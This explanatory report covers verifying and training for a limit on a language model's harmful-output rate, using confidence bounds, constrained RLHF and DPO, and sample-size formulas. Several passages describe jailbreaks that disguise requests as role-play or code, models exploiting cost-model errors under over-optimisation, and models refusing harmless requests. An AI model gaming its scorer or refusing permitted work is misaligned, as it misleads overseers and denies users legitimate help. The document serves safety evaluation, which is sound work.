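# Verifying an upper bound on how often a deployed language model produces harmful output

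## Defining the harmful-output rate and the limit

The harmful-output rate of a language model is the probability that one of its responses is harmful, under a stated definition of harm. A developer may want to promise, before releasing a model, that this rate stays below some limit, and a regulator may want to require it. Meeting the limit requires training that makes harmful responses rare, and verifying it requires showing, from a finite number of tests, that they are rare enough. Verification relies mostly on the kind of statistics that factories and drug regulators have long used. With language models, however, the tester also has to choose what counts as one test and what counts as a failure, and those choices change the measured rate.

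### Sampling, red teaming and the judge

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) sets out the procedure formally. From the text so far, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software then picks one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats until the answer ends. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens.

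A prompt has a distribution of possible answers, so the same model may refuse a dangerous request in the morning and comply with the identical request in the afternoon. A setting called the temperature controls how random the choice of each token is. At temperature zero, the software always picks the most likely token, which is called greedy decoding. At higher temperatures, it picks unlikely tokens more often.

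Developers look for harmful answers by red teaming, in which people or programs write prompts meant to provoke such answers, send them to the model and record its responses. Some of these prompts ask directly for something dangerous. Others are jailbreaks, which disguise the request, for instance as role-play or in code, to get it past the model's safety training.

A judge then classifies each response as harmful or not. Nazeri and colleagues allow the judge to be a list of forbidden words, a trained classifier (often another language model), or a human moderator. The arithmetic is the same for all three, as long as the judge returns a yes or a no for every response.

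### The rate, and four ways to change it

Write *D* for the distribution that prompts come from, *M* for the model with its sampling settings, and *J* for the judge, with *J* = 1 meaning "harmful". The harmful-output rate is

p = P( J(x, y) = 1 ), where the prompt x comes from D and the response y comes from M given x.

The rate involves two random draws, first the prompt and then the answer. The evaluator chooses *D*, *J* and the sampling settings inside *M*. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) argues that a harm rate is not a property of the model, because the same model gets a different figure under a different procedure for eliciting harm, scoring rule, threat model or sampling protocol. Kaur is right, and the differences can be large.

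The harmful-output rate depends on the prompts used to measure it. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) tested the same eight models on plain prompts about hazardous subjects and then on jailbreak versions of those prompts. The share of unsafe responses rose from 11.08% to 18.65%. Both are correct harmful-output rates, so a developer free to choose which one to report could cut its reported rate by a factor of 1.7 without any further training. Neither figure estimates the rate in ordinary traffic, where most people ask for nothing dangerous, and getting from test prompts to real ones is a separate problem.

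The harmful-output rate also depends on the judge. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) used a classifier that gives each response one of five scores between 0 and 1, and counted a response as harmful if it scored 0.75 or higher. A threshold of 0.5 would have given the same or a higher rate for the same responses.

Nazeri and colleagues sampled one model repeatedly on one prompt and saw no harmful responses at temperature 0.7 and four at 1.0. Four events on a single prompt are weak evidence of the size of the effect elsewhere, but they show why a test at one temperature cannot establish the harmful-output rate of a product that runs at another.

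The unit of counting is the easiest of these choices to overlook. Kaur gives an example from the published documentation of Claude 2, an older Anthropic model. The company reported that the model gave a response more harmful than a standard refusal in four cases out of 328 held-out prompts, or 1.2%. But the testers had sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and the documentation doesn't give the number of harmful responses. A claim about deployment needs the rate per response, because users receive individual responses. If one bad response in five was enough to flag a prompt, that rate is between 0.24% (one bad response for each flagged prompt) and 1.2% (all five).

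A trial can also include many prompts. If an expert sends a model a hundred messages, adapting each to the last reply, Kaur counts the whole campaign as one trial because the messages are not independent. Counting them as a hundred trials would make the evidence look far stronger than it is.

### What 95% confidence means

Nobody can observe p directly. A tester observes only the share of harmful responses in a set of trials, which can be far below p. Kaur calculates that a model with a true rate of 0.1% has a 59.4% chance of producing no harmful responses to 520 independent prompts. Observing no harmful outputs is therefore the likely result for such a model, and also for one with a tenth of that rate.

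The remedy is an upper confidence bound, which the tester computes from the sample. Whatever the true rate is, the bound falls below it at most a stated share of the time, say 5%. For zero harmful responses in 520 trials, the 95% bound is 0.57% (the discussion of sample size gives the formula). If the bound is below the limit, the tester can claim at 95% confidence that the limit holds. This result supports a limit of 1% but not one of 0.1%.

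The 95% confidence level describes the procedure. In the formal statement that Nazeri and colleagues give for confidence intervals, the true rate is a fixed, unknown number, and the interval varies from sample to sample. A model that passes therefore does not necessarily have a 95% chance of being under the limit. Suppose a developer tests 1,000 models whose true rates are all slightly above the limit. The procedure will pass up to about 50 of them, which is consistent with 95% confidence, even though all of those passes are wrong.

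Calculating the probability that this particular model is safe requires an estimate of that probability from before the test. Kaur does the calculation for two candidate rates, 0.1% and 0.05%. A run of 520 prompts with no harmful output multiplies the odds of the higher rate by 0.77. Someone who started at even odds should end with a probability of about 44% that the model has the higher rate, and a higher starting probability would give a higher final one. A confidence level needs no starting estimate, which is much of its appeal to a regulator who does not want to argue about whether the developer is too optimistic. But most readers want to know the probability that the model is safe, and a confidence level does not provide it.

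### The certificate and the running example

A certificate, in the sense used from here on, is a claim that the harmful-output rate is under a limit. It has four parts:

1. the limit itself;
2. the confidence level;
3. the distribution of prompts, along with the sampling settings and the unit that counts as one trial;
4. the judge, including any cut-off score.

The claim has no definite meaning if any one of these is missing. It also rests on assumptions, chiefly that the trials are independent, and a certificate should list them. Kaur's template for reporting a red-team result with no failures has 22 fields, several of which are there to check independence, including responses per prompt and correlation between related prompts.

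The following sections use a limit of 0.1% of responses, at 95% confidence, as their example. Supporting this limit takes roughly 3,000 trials if the trials are independent, the judge makes no errors and none of the responses is harmful. If any of these conditions fails, more trials are needed.

Even a limit as low as 0.1% allows many harmful responses on a popular service. A model that answers 10 million times a day with a harmful-output rate of exactly 0.1% produces 10,000 harmful responses a day, and the certificate is still correct.

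### Average rate, worst prompt, at least one failure

The rate p is an average over prompts, and an average can hide a great deal. Angell and colleagues work instead with the probability that one fixed prompt draws a harmful response when the model answers it again and again. They call this the query risk:

q(x) = P( J(x, y) = 1 ), with the prompt x held fixed.

The harmful-output rate is the mean of q(x) over the prompts in *D*. A mean of 0.1% could come from a model with a query risk of 0.1% on every prompt, or from one that never produces harmful output on 999 prompts in 1,000 and always does on the other. The second model is much worse to deploy publicly, because anyone who learns the bad prompt can get harmful output at will, but both models meet the same limit on the mean. A limit on the largest q(x) over all prompts would distinguish them, but sampling random prompts from *D* is a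 poor way to establish that limit, since the worst prompt may never be drawn.

A low risk per query also adds up when the same request is repeated. Angell and colleagues gave five small open models 313 harmful requests without any jailbreak. With one greedy answer per request, Llama-3.1-8B responded harmfully to 1.6% of them. When the researchers sampled 10,000 answers per request at temperature 1.0, it responded harmfully at least once to 74.0%. Olmo-3-7B, the safest of the five, rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

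The 74% is not a harmful-output rate and isn't comparable to a limit like 0.1%, because a request with a query risk of only one in 10,000 has a 63% chance of being counted in it. The experiment does show that sampling a single answer per prompt misses most of the prompts on which these models can fail. The rates from repeated sampling are the relevant ones for a patient user who can press "regenerate".

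Then there is the chance of at least one harmful output over a period. If a model gives n independent responses, each with probability p of being harmful, that chance is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

Angell and colleagues consider a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million risk, which produce one harmful output a day on average. The chance of at least one on any given day is about 63%. In the running example, with 10 million responses a day at 0.1%, that chance is practically 100%. To keep it down to 5% at that volume, p would have to be around one in 200 million, which is some 200,000 times below the limit in the example and too low to verify with an ordinary sample of test prompts.

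Which of the three quantities to limit depends on the harm. An average over all traffic is sensible for rude or mildly improper answers, but it is nearly irrelevant for instructions that could help someone build a weapon, because a single complete answer may be enough to cause the harm.

### Numerical limits in frameworks and standards

Numerical limits of this kind exist, though the ones described here fall short of a certificate. The 0.1% figure has a precedent in AILuminate, a voluntary safety benchmark from MLCommons, an industry consortium that publishes tests for AI systems. MLCommons reserves the top grade, "Excellent", for systems with fewer than 0.1% violating responses, and describes this as its current ideal goal. The lower grades are relative. "Very Good", for example, means fewer than half as many violations as a reference system, so the number it permits changes with the reference.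 None of the grades comes with a confidence level.

China has put numerical limits into a national standard. *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), by the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China, took effect on 1 November 2025 and covers generative AI services offered to the public. It requires at least 90% of a model's sampled outputs to be free of 31 listed risks. The tester draws at least 1,000 questions at random from a bank built around those risks, and the model must reach 90% both when people judge the outputs and when keywords or classifiers do. In a separate test of at least 300 questions that the model ought to refuse, it must refuse at least 95%. It may refuse no more than 5% of the questions that it ought to answer.

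The catalogue entry for *GB/T 45654-2025* (2025), the same document under its official number, classes it as a recommended standard. But the document's introduction presents it as support for the filing and registration of AI services, so it may well carry more weight than "recommended" suggests.

The Chinese output test specifies a limit, a source of prompts and a judge, but it lacks the fourth part of a certificate, a confidence level. The pass mark applies to the observed share of violations, so a model with a true violation rate of 11% would pass a single 1,000-question check about one time in six. The list of risks is also very broad, including both incitement to subvert state power and the disclosure of trade secrets, so a 10% limit on all these harms means something very different from a 10% limit on weapons instructions, for example.

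Developers would usually put such a number in a frontier safety framework, the document in which a company explains how it will handle severe risks from its models. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, lists twelve companies that have published one. xAI (2025), the developer of the Grok models, set two numerical conditions for release in the December 2025 version of its framework. A model had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries on an internal biology and chemistry benchmark, and be dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a test that compares what a model says under pressure to lie with what it says when asked neutrally.

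AI Lab Watch's *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* objected that xAI had not specified whether its 1-in-20 limit applied with or without jailbreaks. xAI had stated a limit but only partly defined the prompt distribution, and the results of Maple and colleagues show how much the harmful-output rate can depend on the part left undefined.

The next version of the framework, which xAI (2026) put into effect on 30 June 2026, contains neither number and sets no other numerical limit on harmful responses. It commits the company to "risk acceptance criteria" with a margin of security and to an overall judgment on the evidence, and an outsider cannot check a model against either.

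## Training a model under a limit on harm

A developer must first train a model that meets the limit before verifying that it does. Training for helpfulness alone is unlikely to produce one, because on some prompts the most helpful answer is also harmful. Researchers have mostly treated this as constrained optimisation, in which the model is made as helpful as possible while some measure of harm stays below a threshold. The standard tool is the Lagrange multiplier, a weight on harm that rises during training while the model is over the threshold and falls when it is under. This can greatly lower the rate of harmful output, but training usually constrains an average score from a learned model rather than the rate itself.

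### Separate labels for helpfulness and harm

Developers commonly make chat models helpful through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of responses to the same prompt. The developer trains a reward model on these comparisons to give higher scores to the responses people prefer. The developer then adjusts the language model until its responses score well. Papers on RLHF call the language model the policy.

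Annotators who give a single overall preference have to weigh helpfulness against harm, and they do so differently. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) instead asked annotators to rank responses separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. When a user asks how to become a serial killer, a complete and well-organised answer ranks higher for helpfulness and a refusal ranks higher for harmlessness, and the annotator doesn't have to decide which matters more. Pairs of annotators agreed 69.00% of the time on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety, compared with 61.65% when they gave one combined preference. Annotators also labelled each response as safe if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories of harm, and as unsafe otherwise.

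Dai and colleagues train a reward model, R, on the helpfulness rankings and a cost model, C, on the harm rankings and safety labels. The cost model gives higher scores to more harmful responses. The labels fix the zero point of the scale, because training pushes the scores of unsafe responses above zero and those of safe responses below it. In the formula they fit, the probability that a response is unsafe is 1/(1 + e^−C), so a cost of 0 corresponds to 50% and a cost of −3 to about 4.7%.

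### The Lagrangian and its two updates

Ideally, no response at all would have a cost above zero. Dai and colleagues considered that too hard to enforce with reinforcement learning and limited the average instead:

maximise E[R] subject to E[C] ≤ d,

where E is the average over prompts and sampled responses, and d is the threshold. The Lagrangian method folds the constraint into a single objective,

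E[R] − λ (E[C] − d), with λ ≥ 0.

The multiplier λ sets how much reward the policy must gain to justify one more unit of harm. Nobody knows the right value in advance, so training adjusts λ while the policy is learning.

1. Sample responses from the current policy to a batch of prompts.
2. Score each response with the reward model and the cost model.
3. Adjust the policy so that responses with a high R − λC become more likely.
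4. Update the multiplier: λ ← max(0, λ + η (mean cost − d)), where η is a small step size.
5. Return to the first step.

If the batch's average cost is above the threshold, λ rises and the next policy update puts more weight on avoiding harm. Once the average is below the threshold, λ falls and the weight shifts back towards helpfulness. Dai and colleagues instead updated the logarithm of λ, which keeps λ positive, and estimated the mean cost with a moving average over recent batches. They also added a KL penalty, as most RLHF does. The KL divergence measures how far the policy's distribution of responses has moved from that of a reference model, normally the model training started from, and a coefficient β sets the strength of the penalty.

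An alternative is to fix λ by hand. Dai and colleagues tried seven fixed values from 0.01 to 100. Values of 0.5 or less and of 5 or more improved one objective at the expense of the other. Values of 1 and 2 did better but, as judged by GPT-4, still did worse than adjusting λ during training.

### Three rounds of Safe RLHF

The main experiment started from Alpaca-7B, a small chat model with few safeguards, and went through three rounds. In each round the researchers collected new responses and labels, retrained the reward and cost models, and ran the constrained training again. Before the second and third rounds they also attacked the latest model by hand and added the prompts that worked. They set the threshold on mean cost at 0 in round one and at −3 in the other two.

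Crowdworkers labelled 53.08% of Alpaca-7B's responses to the evaluation prompts as harmful, compared with 2.45% for Beaver-v3, the model from the third round. Beaver-v3's Elo rating, computed from people's pairwise comparisons, was about 364 points higher than Alpaca-7B's for helpfulness and 238 points higher for harmlessness. In the third round, the model was already well under the threshold, and most of the gain was in reward.

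It is unclear how much of this large improvement came from the Lagrangian method, because each round also added new data and, from the second round on, new red-team prompts. The comparison with fixed weights is better evidence of the multiplier's effect. The 2.45% rate is about 25 times the 0.1% limit in the running example. The evaluation prompts covered the 14 harm categories and included some red-team attacks, so the rate in ordinary traffic may well be lower, but the experiment doesn't measure it.

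### A toy case

A very small example is enough to show how the multiplier can go wrong. Suppose that every prompt has one harmful answer, which earns a reward of 1, and one harmless answer, which earns 0. The policy gives the harmful answer with probability q. Let the cost be 1 for the harmful answer and 0 for the other, so that the mean cost is simply q, and set the limit at 1%. The objective is

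q − λ (q − 0.01) = (1 − λ) q + 0.01 λ.

The best q is 1 when the penalty on harm, λ, is below 1, and 0 when λ is above 1. When λ is exactly 1, every q is equally good. So no value of λ makes the policy we want, with q = 1%, better than all others.

Suppose the updates run with η = 0.1 and the policy moves to its best response each time. A step with q = 1 raises λ by 0.099, and a step with q = 0 lowers it by 0.001. After the start-up phase, training settles into a cycle of one step in which every answer is harmful and 99 steps in which none is. The harmful rate averages 1% over the cycle, exactly the limit, but no single policy in the cycle has that rate. A developer who stopped at a random step would have one chance in a hundred of shipping a model that always gives the harmful answer. Real policies change gradually and swing less than this, but the last iterate (the policy at the moment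 training stops) can still violate a limit that the average of all the iterates meets.

A KL penalty removes the jump. As Liu, Zheng and Sun (2024) show in *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization*, the best policy for a given λ then takes the reference model's probability for each response, multiplies it by exp((R − λC)/β), and rescales so that the probabilities add up to one. In the toy case this gives

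q/(1 − q) = q₀/(1 − q₀) × exp((1 − λ)/β),

where q₀ is the reference model's harmful-output rate. Take q₀ = 10% and β = 0.1. At λ = 1 the rate stays at 10%. It falls to 3.9% at λ = 1.1 and to 1.5% at λ = 1.2, and it reaches the 1% limit at λ ≈ 1.24. With a small enough step size, the updates now converge to that value and the last iterate is fine.

Holding the rate at 0.1%, as in the running example, requires a multiplier of λ ≈ 1.47. Each 0.1 of error in λ changes the odds of a harmful answer by a factor of e, about 2.7. A developer who ended up with λ = 1.37 would have a rate of 0.27%, nearly three times the limit.

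### A limit on mean cost is not a limit on the rate

In the toy case the mean cost and the harmful-output rate were the same number, because the cost was either 0 or 1. The cost model in Safe RLHF can give any score, positive or negative, and very safe answers can then pay for harmful ones. Suppose that 90% of responses have a cost of −2 and the other 10% have a cost of +5. The mean is

0.9 × (−2) + 0.1 × 5 = −1.3.

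The policy is comfortably under a limit of 0, and one response in ten is harmful.

A stricter threshold on the mean cost helps only to a limited extent. If no response can score below −2, a mean of −1.3 shows only that at most 35% of responses score above zero. To guarantee a rate of at most 0.1%, the mean would have to be −1.998 or lower, so nearly every response would have to score close to −2. If the scale has no minimum, the mean cost alone does not limit the rate.

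In this literature, a model can satisfy the safety constraint and still often produce harmful output. Liu and colleagues, for example, sampled five responses to each of 2,000 test prompts and scored them with a cost model. The version of their model they considered best had a mean cost of −0.58, which meets their limit of 0, but with a spread of ±16.70. If that spread is a standard deviation and the costs roughly follow a bell curve, about 49% of the responses were on the harmful side of zero. The same rough calculation gives about one in eight for Beaver-v1, the model from the first round of Safe RLHF, which had a mean cost of −11.64 and a spread of ±10.14. The true shares could be quite different, since cost models tend to separate responses into two clusters.

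### Counting harmful responses directly

The simple fix is to assign a cost of 1 to a harmful response and 0 to a harmless one. The mean cost is then the fraction of responses that the judge labels harmful, and d can be set to the stated limit.

However, harmful responses become too rare to learn from. If the limit and the policy's true rate are both 0.1%, a training batch of 512 responses has about a 60% chance of containing no harmful ones. Every response in such a batch has the same cost, so the cost term gives the policy update no information about which responses to avoid, and λ falls slightly. About 31% of batches contain exactly one harmful response. The observed rate is then 0.195%, nearly double the limit, so λ rises even though the true rate is at the limit. The standard error of the rate in a single batch is 0.14%, which is larger than the limit. Reducing it to a tenth of the limit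 takes about 100,000 responses, or about 195 batches. A moving average can pool that many, but the policy changes over those batches, so the average partly reflects earlier versions of it.

Developers can strengthen the training signal by using red-team prompts, which draw harmful responses more often. The constraint then applies to the harm rate on the red-team mix, and how that rate relates to the rate on any other distribution is unknown. Developers can instead return to a graded cost, which provides a signal in every batch because it scores every response, but then they are again controlling something other than the rate. Most published methods use a graded cost.

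### Constrained and primal-dual DPO

Later researchers have tried to reduce the compute that constrained training needs and to prove properties of the policy it produces. Much of this work builds on direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy directly on pairs of responses, without reinforcement learning. DPO makes the preferred response in each pair more likely and the other less likely, relative to the reference model.

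DPO needs pairs ranked by a single criterion, in this case R − λC, but no annotator ranked pairs that way. In constrained DPO, Liu and colleagues used trained reward and cost models to re-rank existing pairs for the current λ, ran DPO on them, measured the mean cost of the result, updated λ, and repeated. They started from Llama-2-7B and 15,000 training examples from BeaverTails, a public dataset of responses with separate labels for helpfulness and harm. Plain DPO reached a mean reward of 6.16 and a mean cost of 12.45. Constrained DPO with λ = 0.4 reduced the mean cost to −0.58, but also reduced the mean reward to 4.26. Beaver-v1 had a reward of only 0.39, but it came from a different base model, so the results aren't fully comparable.

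They prove strong duality for the optimisation problem, which means that finding the best λ solves the original constrained problem, provided that some policy satisfies the constraint with some margin (the Slater condition). This is easy to believe for a language model, since a model that refuses every dangerous request should meet the condition. However, the proof treats the policy as a free table of probabilities, and a neural network can't represent every such table. The algorithm then returns the highest-reward model among those whose measured mean cost met the limit. This avoids the problem with the last iterate, but because the measurements are noisy, the chosen model's recorded cost will tend to be lower than its true cost.

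*Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (Du, Kong and Srikant, 2025) goes further and proves a guarantee about the trained policy. "Primal-dual" means that the method alternates between updating the policy and updating the multiplier λ. The method first runs ordinary DPO on the helpfulness pairs, then uses the resulting model to supply reward information while training on the harm pairs, so it needs two trained models where Safe RLHF needs three. To update λ, it samples responses and asks annotators several times whether each is safe. With high probability, both the loss of reward and the violation of the mean-cost limit shrink towards zero as the number of rounds K, the number of annotator answers and the amount of preference data grow.

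The theorem has three weaknesses as a certificate. First, it holds for a policy drawn at random from all K rounds, so it limits only the average harm across those policies. In the toy case, a service that picked a new policy from the cycle for every response would meet the 1% limit, but a developer who picked one policy and deployed it might get the one that is always harmful. Second, the error term grows with the number of possible prompts times the number of possible responses. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 10^450 responses of 100 tokens, so the bound is too loose to be useful for a language model. Third, the theorem does not cover parameterized policies, such as neural networks, and Du and colleagues leave that extension to future work.

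The third weakness is that the constraint allows a high rate of unsafe responses. The method assumes that an annotator calls a response unsafe with probability 1/(1 + e^−c), where c is the response's true cost, and it limits the mean of c to at most 0. If every response had a cost of exactly 0, the policy would satisfy this limit, but annotators would call half of its responses unsafe. If all responses had the same cost, c would have to be about −6.9 for annotators to call only 0.1% of them unsafe.

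In the experiments, the main version of the method fixed the multiplier λ at 1, 2, 3 or 4 instead of updating it. A second version updated λ, using a public cost model in place of the annotators, and improved on the fixed version with λ = 2 after less than an hour of further training. Beaver-v3 still scored better than either version on the test prompts of the dataset used for training.

### A fixed penalty in place of the multiplier

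Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, object to guarantees that hold only on average over training, since nobody can average the weights of a large model and expect the average policy to come out. They drop the multiplier updates and maximise

E[R] − λ max(0, E[C] − d)

with a fixed λ. The penalty is zero as long as the mean cost is under the limit. This works beautifully in the toy case. For any λ above 1, reward rises with q up to the limit and the penalty outweighs it afterwards, so the best policy has q = 1% exactly and nothing oscillates.

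A general theorem guarantees that the best policy under this objective exceeds the limit by at most ε if λ is at least R_max/ε, where R_max is the largest possible reward. A policy that breaks the limit can be optimal only if its extra reward is at least as large as its penalty, and the extra reward can't be more than the range of R. (The theorem allows rewards from −R_max to R_max, which is twice the range from 0 to R_max, so this argument would then need twice the λ.) With rewards between 0 and 1 and an allowed excess of 0.01 percentage points on a limit of 0.1%, λ would have to be 10,000. Pandit and colleagues say they use a moderate λ in practice and no information about R_max, so their trained models do not have the theorem's guarantee. The theorem also applies only to the exact optimum, which training a neural network is not guaranteed to find.

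Their cost model is arguably the more useful contribution. They argue that the harm rankings in Safe RLHF distort the cost scale. When annotators compare two harmless responses, they must still rank one as more harmful, and training then raises its cost. A prompt with k responses produces k(k − 1)/2 such comparisons but only k safety labels to counteract the distortion, and the researchers construct a case with five responses in which a safe one is scored as unsafe. They instead trained a classifier on safe and unsafe labels alone, and report that it agrees with human judgments about 92% of the time. Human evaluators preferred the language model trained with this classifier in about 60% of comparisons.

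Pandit and colleagues don't use the fact that a limit on the mean classifier score also limits the share of responses marked as harmful. Scores lie between 0 and 1, so if the mean is m, at most a share 2m of responses can score 0.5 or more (Markov's inequality). A mean of 0.0005 or less would therefore bound the share that the classifier marks as harmful at 0.1%. But harmless responses don't score zero. Two safe answers that they print as examples scored 0.05 and 0.35, and if a typical safe answer scored 0.05, the mean would be about 100 times that limit.

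### Setting the multiplier without retraining

All of these methods change the model's weights, so a new limit requires new training. LARA, which Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) propose in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, does not change the weights. It has the model write several responses to each prompt and returns the one with the highest R − λC. Only λ needs fitting, and they fit it on 2,000 prompts with 20 responses each.

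The fit uses the same formula as the toy case with the KL penalty. For each λ, the researchers reweight the sampled responses and compute the resulting mean cost. The mean cost can only fall as λ rises, so a binary search finds the value that meets the threshold. For Llama-3.2-3B, the mean cost was −3.50 with no penalty. A threshold of −4 required λ = 0.605, −4.25 required 1.662, and −4.5 required 17.4. At −5 no value worked, because the model's own responses weren't safe enough. In every feasible case, the mean cost of the selected responses was below the threshold.

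Chittepu and colleagues set each model's threshold according to what it could achieve in training. They used −4 for the Llama model and +0.8 for Qwen-2.5-3B, which needed a more permissive threshold. This is reasonable for comparing methods, but it means that "meeting the safety budget" is a very different standard for each model, and neither threshold corresponds to a particular rate of harmful output.

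The paper proves that the fitted λ is close to the ideal one with high probability. As the toy case showed, a small error in λ can still produce a large error in the rate. The theorem's constants are also so large that, with the toy case's rewards and costs, β = 0.1 and a search range for λ from 0 to 2, it would need more than 10^100 sampled responses per prompt before it applied. The experiments suggest that the method may work well with 20, but the theorem doesn't explain why.

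Safe RLHF still had the best balance of helpfulness and harmlessness in a comparison on 1,024 test prompts, so LARA's advantages are that it takes little compute and is adjustable.

| Method | Convergence of the optimisation | Mean cost under its limit |
|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF (Dai and colleagues) | Not proved | Controlled in training, not proved |
| Constrained DPO (Liu and colleagues) | Strong duality, for unrestricted policies and ideal data | Measured on samples |
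| Primal-dual DPO (Du and colleagues) | Proved for a random draw from all rounds | Proved up to an error term, for the same draw |
| Certifiable Safe RLHF (Pandit and colleagues) | Assumed: the result concerns the exact optimum | Proved within ε, if λ is large enough |
| LARA (Chittepu and colleagues) | Error in λ bounded | Holds at the ideal λ, for whole responses drawn from the reweighted model |

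None of the five methods proves a bound on how often a model produces harmful output. HC-RLHF, which builds on Safe RLHF, adds a statistical test on held-out data. That test belongs in the discussion of accepting or rejecting a trained model.

### Over-optimisation and refusals

Even a perfect guarantee on mean cost would cover only the cost model's scores, not actual harm. Training favours responses with low cost scores, including some that score low because the cost model is wrong about them. Harder optimisation finds more of these responses, a problem known as over-optimisation. Safe RLHF reports that its cost model classified 95.62% of test responses correctly in the first round, then 84.54% and 85.88% in the next two. With an error rate around 15%, a cost model could miss far more harmful responses than a limit of 0.1% allows. Retraining the cost model each round on the newest policy's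 responses, as Dai and colleagues did, corrects some of the errors that the policy has come to exploit, and a KL penalty limits how far the policy can move from its reference model to exploit others.

In the LARA experiments, raising λ clearly changed the scores from the reward and cost models used for evaluation. When GPT-4o-mini rated the selected responses instead, both helpfulness and harmlessness stayed almost flat. Chittepu and colleagues attribute this to the rater, which tended not to distinguish the two qualities (its two ratings had a correlation of 0.73, against 0.13 for the scoring models). They may be right, but flat ratings would also be expected if a higher λ mostly selected responses that score well on cost models without being much safer. The experiment can't separate these explanations, but human labels on the same responses could.

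Training can also lower cost by making the model refuse more. Any cost model will usually assign a refusal a low cost, and a large λ may lead the policy to refuse harmless requests that resemble dangerous ones. Beaver-v1's mean reward was 0.39, compared with the 1.78 that Liu and colleagues measured for a model without this kind of safety training. The gap is consistent with such refusals, but reward scores don't count refusals and the base models differed.

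A response that includes a refusal can still be unsafe. Dai and colleagues print one in which Beaver-v1 declined to name the ideal murder weapon and then discussed which weapons would suit. Conversely, Pandit and colleagues found that Safe RLHF's cost model scored a plain refusal as unsafe, apparently because it contained words like "dangerous" and "unethical".

A limit on harm alone does not prevent excessive refusal, since a model that refused every prompt without saying anything harmful would satisfy it. The Chinese standard therefore caps refusals of legitimate questions at 5%, and developers can apply a similar cap in training. The Lagrangian method allows any number of constraints, each with its own multiplier, so developers can add one that limits the refusal rate on harmless prompts. Refusals at 5% are common enough to count in a batch, with about 26 in 512 harmless prompts, while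 harmful responses at 0.1% are not.

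## Computing the upper bound and choosing the sample size

Once a model is trained, its developer has to test it on fresh prompts and compute an upper confidence bound from the number of harmful responses. Software can do this with a short formula. Choosing the number of trials before the test is harder, because that number determines both which limits a good result can support and how likely a good model is to get that result. In this section, a failure is a trial with a harmful response, and we assume that the trials are independent and the judge makes no mistakes.

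### No failures: the rule of three

If a model's harmful-output rate is p, one trial is harmless with probability 1 − p, and n independent trials are all harmless with probability (1 − p)^n. This probability falls as p rises. The upper confidence bound is the rate at which it has fallen to δ, the accepted chance of error, which is 5% here:

(1 − p)^n = δ, so p = 1 − δ^(1/n).

A model with any higher rate would have had less than a 5% chance of producing this clean result. Rearranging the equation gives the number of trials that a limit requires:

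n = ln δ / ln(1 − p).

For a limit of 0.1%, ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 = 2,994.2, so the test needs 2,995 trials. A model with a failure rate of exactly 0.1% would have no failures in that many trials 4.996% of the time.

For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, and ln 0.05 is −2.996. The bound is therefore close to 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. It has long been used in medicine. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons who report no complications in a series of more than 30 patients. By this rule, a surgeon with no complications in 300 operations can claim only that the risk is below about 1%. For 0 failures in 520 prompts, the rule gives 0.58%, and the exact formula gives the 0.57% quoted earlier.

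Lowering the limit requires far more extra trials than raising the confidence. In the running example, raising the confidence from 95% to 99% increases the number of trials by about half, to 4,603. Lowering the limit from 0.1% to 0.01% instead increases it tenfold, to 29,956.

### One or more failures: the Clopper-Pearson bound

The same reasoning works when there are k failures. The upper bound is the rate at which the chance of seeing k failures or fewer has fallen to δ:

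Σ (from i = 0 to k) C(n, i) p^i (1 − p)^(n − i) = δ,

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose which i of the n trials fail. Clopper and Pearson published this bound in 1934. As Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, note, its solution is a percentile of a beta distribution, a standard family of distributions on the range from 0 to 1. For the one-sided 95% bound it is the 95th percentile of Beta(k + 1, n − k), which any statistics package can compute.

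| Failures | 95% bound after 520 trials | 95% bound after 2,995 trials | Trials needed for a 0.1% limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.57% | 0.10% | 2,995 |
| 1 | 0.91% | 0.16% | 4,742 |
| 2 | 1.21% | 0.21% | 6,294 |

One failure in 2,995 trials raises the bound by more than half, although the observed rate is only 0.03%. Nazeri and colleagues saw the same kind of jump when they kept recomputing the bound while sampling answers to one prompt. The bound fell slowly during each run of harmless answers and rose abruptly at each harmful one.

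The tester therefore has to fix the number of trials and the number of allowed failures before starting. Suppose a tester plans 2,995 trials, sees one failure, and extends the test to 4,742 trials, passing the model if there are no more failures. A model with a true failure rate of exactly 0.1% then has a 7.6% chance of passing at one stage or the other. If the tester would also extend the test to 6,294 trials after a second failure, the chance is 9.4%, nearly double the error rate stated on the certificate.

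Testers can also confuse one-sided and two-sided intervals. A certificate needs only an upper bound, so the whole 5% error can be allotted to the upper end. A two-sided interval splits the error equally between the two ends. Nazeri and colleagues compute a two-sided interval, as does the sample code in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025), a paper on error bars for language model evaluations. For 0 failures in 2,995 trials, a two-sided 95% interval ends at 0.12%, and lowering that to 0.1% takes 3,688 trials. A tester whose software offers only two-sided intervals can get the one-sided 95% bound from the upper end of a 90% interval.

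### Hoeffding's inequality

Several other formulas turn the same data into an upper bound, and they disagree widely. Hoeffding's inequality applies to the average of any independent scores between 0 and 1. If the observed mean is m, the true mean is at most

m + √( ln(1/δ) / 2n )

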